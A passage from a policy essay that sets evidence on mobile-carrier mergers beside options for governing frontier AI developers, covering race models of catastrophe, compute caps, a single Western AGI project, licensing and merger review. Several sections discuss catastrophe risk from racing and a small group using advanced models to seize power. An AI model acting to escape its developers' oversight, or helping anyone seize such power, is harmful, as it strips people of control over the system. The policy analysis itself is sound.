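*No 'Cozy Triopoly'* (Hazlett and Crandall, 2024) gives the most favourable account of the American merger. It takes an official index of the prices wireless carriers charge and adjusts it for general producer price inflation. The real price fell by 9.8 percent in the three years before the merger and by 15.3 percent in the three years after it.

There was no comparison country, and the adjustment for inflation accounts for much of the larger fall in real prices after the merger. General inflation was low before the merger and high in 2021 and 2022. If carriers had left their dollar prices unchanged while producer prices in general rose by 18 percent, the real price would have fallen by just over 15 percent. The larger fall is weak evidence that competition increased, because carriers sell on fixed monthly plans and had fewer rising costs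 than, say, food producers. Customers still gain when their phone bills rise more slowly than other prices.

Their other evidence is more persuasive. In the version published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they report that the national carriers invested $63.5 billion in 2020 and 2021, up from $58.9 billion in the two years before. T-Mobile more than made up for the loss of Sprint's spending. By July 2023 its 5G network was more than twice as fast as either rival's. But every carrier was building 5G in these years, so the merger cannot account for the whole increase in investment.

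Hazlett and Crandall also looked at share prices. If the merger had made it easier for all three carriers to charge more, AT&T and Verizon should have gained from it. Between April 2018 and May 2023, their shares did about 40 percent worse than the stock market, while T-Mobile's did 42 percent better. This fits their view that T-Mobile became a stronger competitor. But other things could have affected the shares over those five years, including AT&T's expensive move into film and television. *Competitive Effects of T-Mobile/Sprint*, a law-review article that the International Center for Law & Economics also released, uses the same kinds of evidence and likewise concludes that consumers gained.

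The Finnish research firm Rewheel reached the opposite conclusion by comparing countries. According to PhoneArena's *T-Mobile blamed for sky high prices for consumers in the US*, the firm found that monthly prices were two to three times higher in countries with three carriers than in those with four, and prices per gigabyte five to six times higher. The comparison shows that American service is expensive but not how much the merger contributed, because the United States was already expensive when it had four carriers and differs from most of Europe in wages, distances and the size of typical plans.

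Customers of AT&T and Verizon have sued over the merger, arguing that it let their carriers charge more too. They allege in their complaint, published by the law firm Lieff Cabraser, that T-Mobile raised prices after the merger and that the data show harm to consumers and small businesses. The plaintiffs are seeking damages, so they have an interest in these claims, as the merging firms did in the promises they made to win approval.

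A hypothetical example shows how both sides can be right about their own numbers. In 2020, a customer pays $50 a month and uses 5 GB. In 2023, the same customer pays $53 and uses 12 GB, while overall prices have risen 18 percent. In another country, which kept four carriers, the bill falls from $30 to $27.

| Measure | Result for the American customer |
|---|---|
| Bill in dollars | Up 6% |
| Bill adjusted for inflation | Down 10% |
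| Price per gigabyte | Down 56% |
| Bill compared with the other country in 2023 | 96% higher |
| Change in the bill compared with the other country's change | 18% higher |

Hazlett and Crandall's figure corresponds to the second row and Rewheel's to the fourth. The last row, difference-in-differences, comes closest to the effect of a merger, though its accuracy depends on the choice of comparison country. The real American figures may differ considerably from these, but neither a fall in the inflation-adjusted price nor a high price compared with Europe is enough to show whether the merger did harm.

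### Vodafone and Three after one year

Frontier Economics' *The Vodafone-Three merger* (2026) assesses, at Vodafone's request, the first year of the merger, which took effect in May 2025. Its strongest evidence concerns quality. Between April 2025 and March 2026, average 5G download speeds rose by 38 percent for Vodafone's customers and 9 percent for Three's. By February 2026, letting each firm's customers use the other's masts had closed coverage gaps totalling more than 16,500 square kilometres.

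These gains are real and came sooner than critics of mergers usually expect, but it is less certain that they required a merger. Several independent carriers in other countries share masts in this way. It is unclear whether Vodafone and Three would have agreed to do so as rivals. The FCC's staff raised the same question in 2011 about the efficiencies AT&T promised.

The evidence on prices is thinner. Frontier Economics reports that plans sold without a phone stayed about the same price or became slightly cheaper after inflation, and that the price per gigabyte fell faster than its earlier trend. The trend comparison uses only two quarters of post-merger data and no control countries. Data use on Three's network grew by 26 percent in the year to March 2026, up from 9 percent the year before, which lowers the price per gigabyte even if plan prices don't change. In a footnote, Frontier acknowledges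 that official inflation data show a material increase in mobile prices, but says the increase began well before the merger and is hard to reconcile with the rest of the evidence.

Even accurate price data cannot yet show what the merged firm would charge without the CMA's temporary caps, which still apply to some of its tariffs. Stable prices in 2025 and 2026 may mean that competition is still strong or only that the caps are working. Prices after the caps expire in 2028 will be more informative.

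### How much depends on the number

Besides the effect of concentration, Genakos and colleagues estimated the effect of the number of carriers on bills. Bills were about 16 percent lower in countries with four carriers than in those with two or three. For countries with five or more, the estimated reduction was 8 percent, but the margin of error includes zero. These results support the view that the fourth carrier matters to customers, but are much weaker evidence about a fifth. They also cover only bills, so they cannot show that four is the best number once network costs are included.

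Each new entrant lowered bills by about 9 percent, while each exit, usually through a merger, raised them by about 4 percent. One reason for the difference may be that authorities attach remedies to mergers. Another may be that the carriers that leave are often small and weak, whereas a newcomer has to price aggressively to win customers, as Free Mobile did in France. If so, a regulator that lets a weak carrier exit and then licenses a determined entrant could end up with the same number of carriers and lower prices.

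The price effects of individual mergers also differ from the average by more than concentration can explain. The European version of the model, which uses only the change in the HHI, predicts price rises of 6.6 percent for Austria in 2013 and 3.7 percent for the Netherlands in 2007. Studies of those two mergers found rises several times as large, at least for some customers and for a time. Prices did not rise after the Austrian merger of 2006, when the Commission strengthened the smallest carriers. Some of these gaps come from differences in method, but they are consistent with the factors authorities examine in a merger review: how closely the two firms compete, how strong their remaining rivals are, and whether anyone else can enter.

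A regulator that knows only that its country is about to go from four carriers to three could reasonably expect bills to be 4 to 16 percent higher than they would otherwise be. It could also expect each remaining carrier to invest more, but not total investment in the country to rise.

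## Applying these tools to frontier AI developers

Mobile regulators wanted low prices and good networks, and disagreed mainly about whether three or four carriers would provide both. Proposals about frontier AI developers, the firms that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, also have other aims, and these favour different numbers of firms.

| Aim | Number it favours | Main reason | Main doubt |
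|---|---|---|---|
| Low prices and wide access | Several | Rivals compete for customers | Each has to pay for its own research and training |
| Less racing | Few, or one | A developer with no close rival can afford to be careful | Foreign rivals remain |
| Security against theft | Few, or one | Thieves have fewer targets | A single target attracts stronger attacks |
| Less concentrated power | Several | Rivals can expose and restrain each other | A handful of firms may already have too much power |

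### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known argument for fewer developers. It uses a mathematical model of teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

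A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e. The "enmity" e is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins and 1 if it thinks another team's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety level by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to another team is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety. More teams therefore mean less safety, because each is less likely to be the one whose AI goes wrong.

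The model also covers teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas, in two cases. In the first, risk-taking matters a lot and the teams are hostile (μ = 1, e = 1). In the second, skill matters more and the teams are less hostile (μ = 5, e = 0.5).

| What teams know | μ = 1, e = 1: two teams | Five teams | μ = 5, e = 0.5: two teams | Five teams |
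|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely, but not in the second setting when teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Armstrong and colleagues considered this an exception and thought encouraging teams to merge would be the most useful step.

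Which teams merge may matter more than how many remain. When capabilities are public and e is 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. If the top two merge and keep a capability of 0.9, the lead grows to 0.4 and the chance falls to 60 percent. If the second and third merge instead and reach 0.85, the lead shrinks to 0.05 and the chance rises to 95 percent. Mobile authorities sometimes approve a merger because it turns two weak carriers into a strong rival for the leaders, but in this model a merger of that kind makes disaster more likely.

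The model leaves out customers, regulators and second chances. It also assumes a disaster hurts every firm equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes. A firm that expected its own disaster to hurt it more than its rivals, for example through lawsuits, would be more careful.

Later models suggest that the number of firms does not determine how they behave. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms continually adjust their speed as safety research advances. If the danger is moderate, racing and holding back are both stable outcomes. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that competition can make firms release AI too early, but that firms may also wait to learn from their rivals' experiments, so too few enter.

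### Fewer developers or a common speed limit

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to compare reducing the number of developers with slowing them all. Its model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models) to devote to making its models more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research but gives rivals a better chance of leading the market.

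A developer accepts another month's delay only if it reduces the accumulated danger by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of developers, and r is the monthly discount rate. The parameter κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning the market, and π is the winner's prize as a share of the industry's value. The first term grows with N because each developer counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second grows with N because each developer has more rivals to take the prize from. With Gan's figures, the threshold is 5.0 percent for two developers, 8.3 percent for three and 10.6 percent for four.

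| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Going from three developers to two cuts the risk by 22 percentage points, while a rule that sets the same pace for all three cuts it by 69 points. If only one of the three slowed to that pace, the risk would still be 57 percent. With a single developer, the threshold falls to r, as it does under the common rule, so one domestic developer would be as cautious as three bound by that rule.

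These percentages are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that three developers would spend half their compute on research. The model also leaves out foreign rivals and the value of AI to customers. The comparison between the tools still carries over. If racing is the problem, a limit on speed deals with it directly, while a merger does so only by removing a competitor.

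Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, hold the industry's total resources fixed and find that dividing them among more firms shifts resources from safety towards speed. They think consolidation could help in some circumstances, but they also list alternatives: limits on resources, ways for firms to commit themselves, and a cautious public developer.

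### A single Western project

If having fewer developers reduces racing, the extreme case is a single developer. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers merging all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. It concludes, with great uncertainty, that the merger would probably do more harm than good.

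A single project would reduce racing among Western firms, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside it might still compete, and regulation could slow firms that stay separate too. Competition can also improve safety, since rivals have reasons to examine each other's systems and to look responsible by publishing safety research.

Pooling American chips in one project could either ease or worsen the race with China. It might increase the US lead and leave more time to slow down later. But China might pool its own chips in response, and a government that had created the project to beat China might find it politically hard to pause.

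Security presents a similar trade-off. Suppose each of four projects has an independent 10 percent chance a year that someone steals its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 percent. A single project with the same defences would face a 10 percent risk. But if it attracted more determined attacks and its risk rose to 30 percent, most of the advantage of having one project would be gone.

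Forethought objects to a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. The project would work closely with the US government and have no rival with the expertise and the motive to expose misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best models to the public. At worst, a small group could use those models to seize power permanently.

The project could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. That would resemble a country with one mobile network and many resellers. GAO found that resellers did little to restrain even two carriers. Forethought argues that market mechanisms inside a single project would be a matter of policy, so they would be easier to reverse than competition between several projects.

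The disagreement with the race models depends on whether a government can make several developers slow down. If it can, merging them into a single project adds little safety and concentrates a lot of power. Otherwise, a merger may be one of the few ways to stop them racing, though only within the West. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a joint project between governments, which might extend the idea further, but Forethought does not plan to continue most of that work.

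### Compute compared with spectrum

Spectrum policy works because no carrier can operate without spectrum and the state decides who may use it. The nearest equivalent for AI developers is compute, together with the data centres and electricity it needs. The comparison below is an inference from how the two inputs work.

| | Spectrum | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies it | The state, through licences | Chipmakers, cloud companies and power suppliers |
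| Total amount | Fixed until the regulator releases more | Grows as companies make chips and build data centres |
| Can rivals have it at the same time? | Not the same frequencies in the same place | Yes, each can buy its own |
| Where a firm must use it | Near its customers | Almost anywhere with power and a data connection |
| How a firm can manage with less | More masts | Better training methods |

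Governments still have some control over compute. The best chips depend on a few companies, including Nvidia in the United States, TSMC in Taiwan and the equipment maker ASML in the Netherlands, so those countries can restrict exports. Governments also decide whether a data centre gets planning permission and, in many places, how soon it gets a grid connection. They can use these powers to slow or refuse new compute, but not to divide the existing supply among firms the way the FCC divided 40 MHz between two cellular licences.

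Control over compute also matters less if developers need less of it for each model. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability. A reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the strongest models could be among the exceptions that used more compute.

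An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,000 of them three months. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year, then two years later about 3,600 of the same chips could reach that capability in the same time. Carriers can also use spectrum more efficiently, but they cannot run a mobile network without any.

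Kaplan nevertheless called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A developer runs many experiments before it trains a finished model, and it needs additional chips to serve customers. Tadepalli argues that growth in research compute explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, and that this favours rules limiting research compute (*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, 2026).

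In the model Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Halving a developer's compute would slow its progress by about 27 percent. The developer could make up the difference with about 76 percent more research labour, which AI systems can increasingly supply. A limit on compute would therefore slow a developer, but probably by a smaller percentage than it cuts compute.

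### Foreign developers and open models

Mobile markets are national, so a government can influence how many carriers compete for its residents. But AI models reach customers over the internet. If a model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published its weights, anyone can download it and run it on their own or rented chips.

Open models are only a few months behind closed ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures each open model's lag by when a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about four months.

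The number of frontier developers is also uncertain, because it depends on the cutoff. On these figures, if a developer counts as long as its best public model is within 100 days of the leader, Moonshot qualifies and Amazon doesn't, but both qualify at 180 days. The FCC never had this difficulty in counting cellular licensees. Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the lag behind the true frontier could be longer.

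Open models help a regulator concerned with prices. A company that runs a downloaded model resembles a reseller, but it does not depend on a rival's wholesale terms, because the developer cannot take back the copy. It depends on the developer only for the next version. Even if the United States had only one frontier developer, that developer could not charge much more than the cost of running an open model three months older, at least to customers who would accept the older model.

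The same open-weight models are a problem for a regulator trying to slow a race. Merging all the American developers would leave Moonshot and its Chinese rivals in place. Limiting downloads would be difficult both practically and politically. According to Mozilla, Washington debated banning open weights in 2026 and decided against it.

Gan's model is a reason to see a benefit in open publication as well as a danger. If every developer published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, developers publish months late and keep much of their research private, so they still have a lead to compete for.

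### Capping compute

The US government came closest to a compute cap with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule let 18 close allies buy advanced chips freely and kept the bans on sales to countries such as China. It limited most other countries to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips each through 2027, though some buyers could get more under special licences.

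The rule also set percentage limits on American companies that wanted general permission to build data centres abroad. Such a company had to keep at least 50 percent of its AI computing power in the United States. It could place no more than 25 percent outside the United States and the allied countries, and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group. A company with a million chips, for example, could have sent at most 70,000 to India.

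These limits restricted where a company could put its own chips but didn't cap its share of the industry's compute. They were meant to keep frontier AI in the United States and allied countries, rather than to preserve a number of developers. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The national ceiling would have become outdated anyway, since 50,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months by the estimate above.

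A cap modelled on the FCC's would instead limit each developer's share of all compute. At 25 percent, at least four firms would have to share the total, just as the 45 MHz cap guaranteed four licence holders for 180 MHz. Four carriers at the spectrum limit would leave a fifth with nothing to buy, but a fifth AI developer can order new chips. If four developers have a million chips each and a fifth buys 250,000, the total rises to 4.25 million, and the shares of the first four fall to 23.5 percent.

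The four could then grow as fast as they liked, provided they grew at about the same rate. With two million chips each, they would hold 24.2 percent each, still below the cap. A percentage cap would therefore restrain only a firm that pulled ahead of the others, and would not slow a race in which all four kept pace. A developer with 1.6 million of the world's four million chips would have to give some up or wait until the total reached 6.4 million.

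The regulator would also have to decide which chips to count. If it counted only those in the United States, developers could build abroad, but a worldwide count would require figures from China. It might count only chips used for research, but an inspector would find it hard to track when developers move chips from serving customers to research.

A cap on compute would need a rule for counting minority stakes, as the FCC's spectrum cap did. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, so under the FCC's old 20 percent rule Microsoft would have had to count all of OpenAI's compute as its own. Google's stake in Anthropic, which was 14 percent in 2025 according to court filings, would have fallen below the threshold. Developers also rent much of their compute from cloud companies, and a cap that counted only owned chips would miss it.

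Existing AI laws use compute mainly to determine which developers they cover. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, imposes safety and reporting duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, but does not limit how many models they may train. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said in December 2026 that this threshold could miss capable models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic now proposes 10²⁵ and expects the change to affect it more than most other developers. A fixed compute threshold becomes too loose as developers need less compute for the same capability, whereas the FCC's fixed limit in megahertz became too strict as carriers needed more spectrum.

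One alternative is to limit what a model can do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed basing the limit on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text in the first stage of training. Each developer would commit not to pass an agreed level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that the measure doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could stay within the limit and still make its models more capable.

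### Public compute as reserved access

Public compute is the closest equivalent to a set-aside. The US National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, gives researchers time on government and donated machines. Britain opened the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol in 2025, and the EU plans several "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. According to Mozilla, a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code.

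These programmes help universities and small firms, but most are too small to produce a frontier developer. Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips, less than 3 percent of the roughly 200,000 that Elon Musk's xAI had in its Memphis data centre in 2025. If Isambard-AI's chips did as much useful work as H100s, it could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about two months. But it could not also run the many experiments needed beforehand or serve millions of customers afterwards.

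Public compute also gives a newcomer less than reserved spectrum does. Free Mobile and Videotron got exclusive rights for many years and could raise money to build networks that used them. A start-up given six months on a public machine ends up with a trained model, but must buy any further compute at market prices. The German merger remedy, in which Drillisch bought a fixed share of Telefónica's network capacity for years, may be a better model for compute policy. A government could similarly require large cloud companies to sell long-term capacity to smaller developers. It would then face the same problem of supervising a supplier that competes with its customers.

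Experience in telecoms suggests choosing entrants with other sources of income, as Free Mobile had. In AI, this would favour established technology companies, which would add a competitor but do little to address concerns about those companies' power. A government that wants to reduce racing between developers should hesitate to fund another one, unless it follows Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' suggestion and makes the new developer a cautious public one.

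### Mergers, partnerships and hiring deals

A competition authority that wanted to preserve the number of developers could review their mergers, as it does with carriers. It would first need to define the market, and market shares would be an even weaker guide to market power than they are in mobile. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, measures concentration at each step separately and warns against inferring market power directly from concentration, since efficient firms may have won more customers.

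Developers have so far combined more through investments than through full mergers. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported on the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The cloud companies had received equity, a share of revenue in some cases, and some rights to be consulted or to exercise control. The developers had promised to spend much of the money on their partners' cloud services. The staff thought such deals could make it expensive for developers to switch suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about their competitors. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

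The developers' position resembles that of DISH, which had to buy network access from its rivals while it built its own network. But OpenAI and Anthropic had fast-growing revenue and several possible suppliers, and they have become leading developers, so a company that depends on a rival can still succeed.

Britain's CMA looked at the same three partnerships and decided that it lacked the power to review any of them as a merger, so it did not rule on whether they were harmful. In September 2024 it found that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for review, because Anthropic's British turnover was below £70 million and the two companies together did not meet its 25 percent share-of-supply test. In November 2024 it found that Google's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify either. In March 2025, after a 15-month inquiry, it found that Microsoft had influenced OpenAI's policy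 since 2019 but had not gained control, so there was no new merger to examine.

Hiring deals can fall outside a merger law for a different reason. The law usually applies when one firm buys another's shares or assets, or gains control of its business. A buyer can instead hire a developer's leaders and most of its researchers, and pay the company for a non-exclusive licence to its technology. The company still exists, its shareholders keep their shares, and its investors get their money from the licence fee. But it may no longer be able to train a frontier model, much as UScellular still exists as a company but is no longer a carrier.

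Microsoft made such a deal with the developer Inflection in March 2024. It hired two of the three founders and most of the staff, and reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million. The CMA decided that it could review the deal because the team and its know-how amounted to a business. It cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor. The European Commission also thought the deal was a merger, but the deal fell below the EU's turnover thresholds. Seven member states had asked the Commission to take the case, but they withdrew their requests after a court ruled that member states could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves.

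An authority could close part of this gap by counting teams able to train a frontier model, rather than counting companies. It would then ask whether a deal, whatever its legal form, leaves one fewer such team. However, researchers are free to leave, and a rule that stopped a large firm from hiring a failing developer's staff would hurt the staff more than the firm.

The largest AI merger so far did not reduce the number of developers. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion. Musk already ran both companies. SpaceX did not train frontier models, so an HHI calculated from developers' market shares would not have changed. The merger gave xAI a richer owner, which may have kept xAI competing. Whether an authority would welcome that depends on whether it wants more developers or less racing.

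If two leading developers merged, an authority might want a remedy that created a replacement competitor, as the Justice Department tried to do with DISH. This would be easier than in mobile in one respect, because a merged developer could give the buyer a copy of its model weights and keep using them itself, while T-Mobile could not keep a frequency it sold. But the copy would lose its value quickly. On Raschka's figures, an open-weight model would match it in about three months. Each copy would also add another place from which the weights could be stolen. A lasting competitor would need researchers, a long-term supply of compute and paying customers, and DISH never had enough customers.

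### Licensing developers

A government could cap the number of developers by requiring licences and issuing only a few. None of the main American bills proposes this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, the SAFE AI Act, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would go furthest by requiring companies to get the regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model.

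A licence of that kind, like a driving licence, is available to anyone who passes the test. The FCC issued only two cellular licences in each area because it thought there was too little spectrum for more. Chips do not interfere with each other the way radio signals do, so an AI regulator would need another reason for choosing a number, such as how many developers its inspectors could supervise. It would also have to defend that number against every firm it turned away.

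Licensing can reduce the number of developers even if it sets no formal limit. In the earlier Cournot example, with a fixed cost of 200, four firms earn 56 each. If testing and audits cost each firm another 60, four firms would lose money, but three could stay and earn 140 each after paying for them. The effect is smaller if the rules exempt smaller developers, as SB 53 does for some duties, or if compliance costs little compared with training. The latter is probably true for the largest developers but not for those trying to catch up.

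The leading developers' support for regulation therefore makes some people suspicious. In July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan, and all three wanted independent testing and a body led by the United States (Constantin, 2026, *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*). By December the companies were calling for strict limits (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) notes that some competitors, advocates and governments have pushed back. The Civitas Institute argues that protecting incumbents through regulation is as harmful as letting them merge.

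*How an "AI freeze" could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports a similar worry about a slowdown. Whether the worry is justified depends on the rule. If every developer had to stop where it was, the leaders would keep their lead. If the limit applied only to models above a certain capability, smaller firms could catch up while the leaders waited. That would help competition, but it would also bring more developers close to dangerous capabilities at the same time.

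Approval before release would do little about racing inside the companies, because a developer can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses this principle along with several others in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Such a limit would resemble Gan's common rule more than any tool mobile regulators used.

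Developers could also agree on a pace among themselves, but competition law may hinder this. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House that commits them to audits and regular meetings on safety standards. The accord does not limit speed, and Gan calculates that it would leave the incentive to race unchanged. Felstead (2026) argues that developers want to cooperate on safety but fear antitrust liability, and that policymakers already have the means to reassure them.

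Their fear has some basis. Competition law normally forbids a few large firms from agreeing to hold back their products, and developers that meet to discuss research could also end up discussing prices. Gan suggests allowing standards on safety and the pace of research while still forbidding agreements on prices or output. The line between the two is not very clear, because delaying a better model restricts output. A limit set by law would avoid most of this difficulty, since developers would be obeying the government and would not need an agreement with each other.
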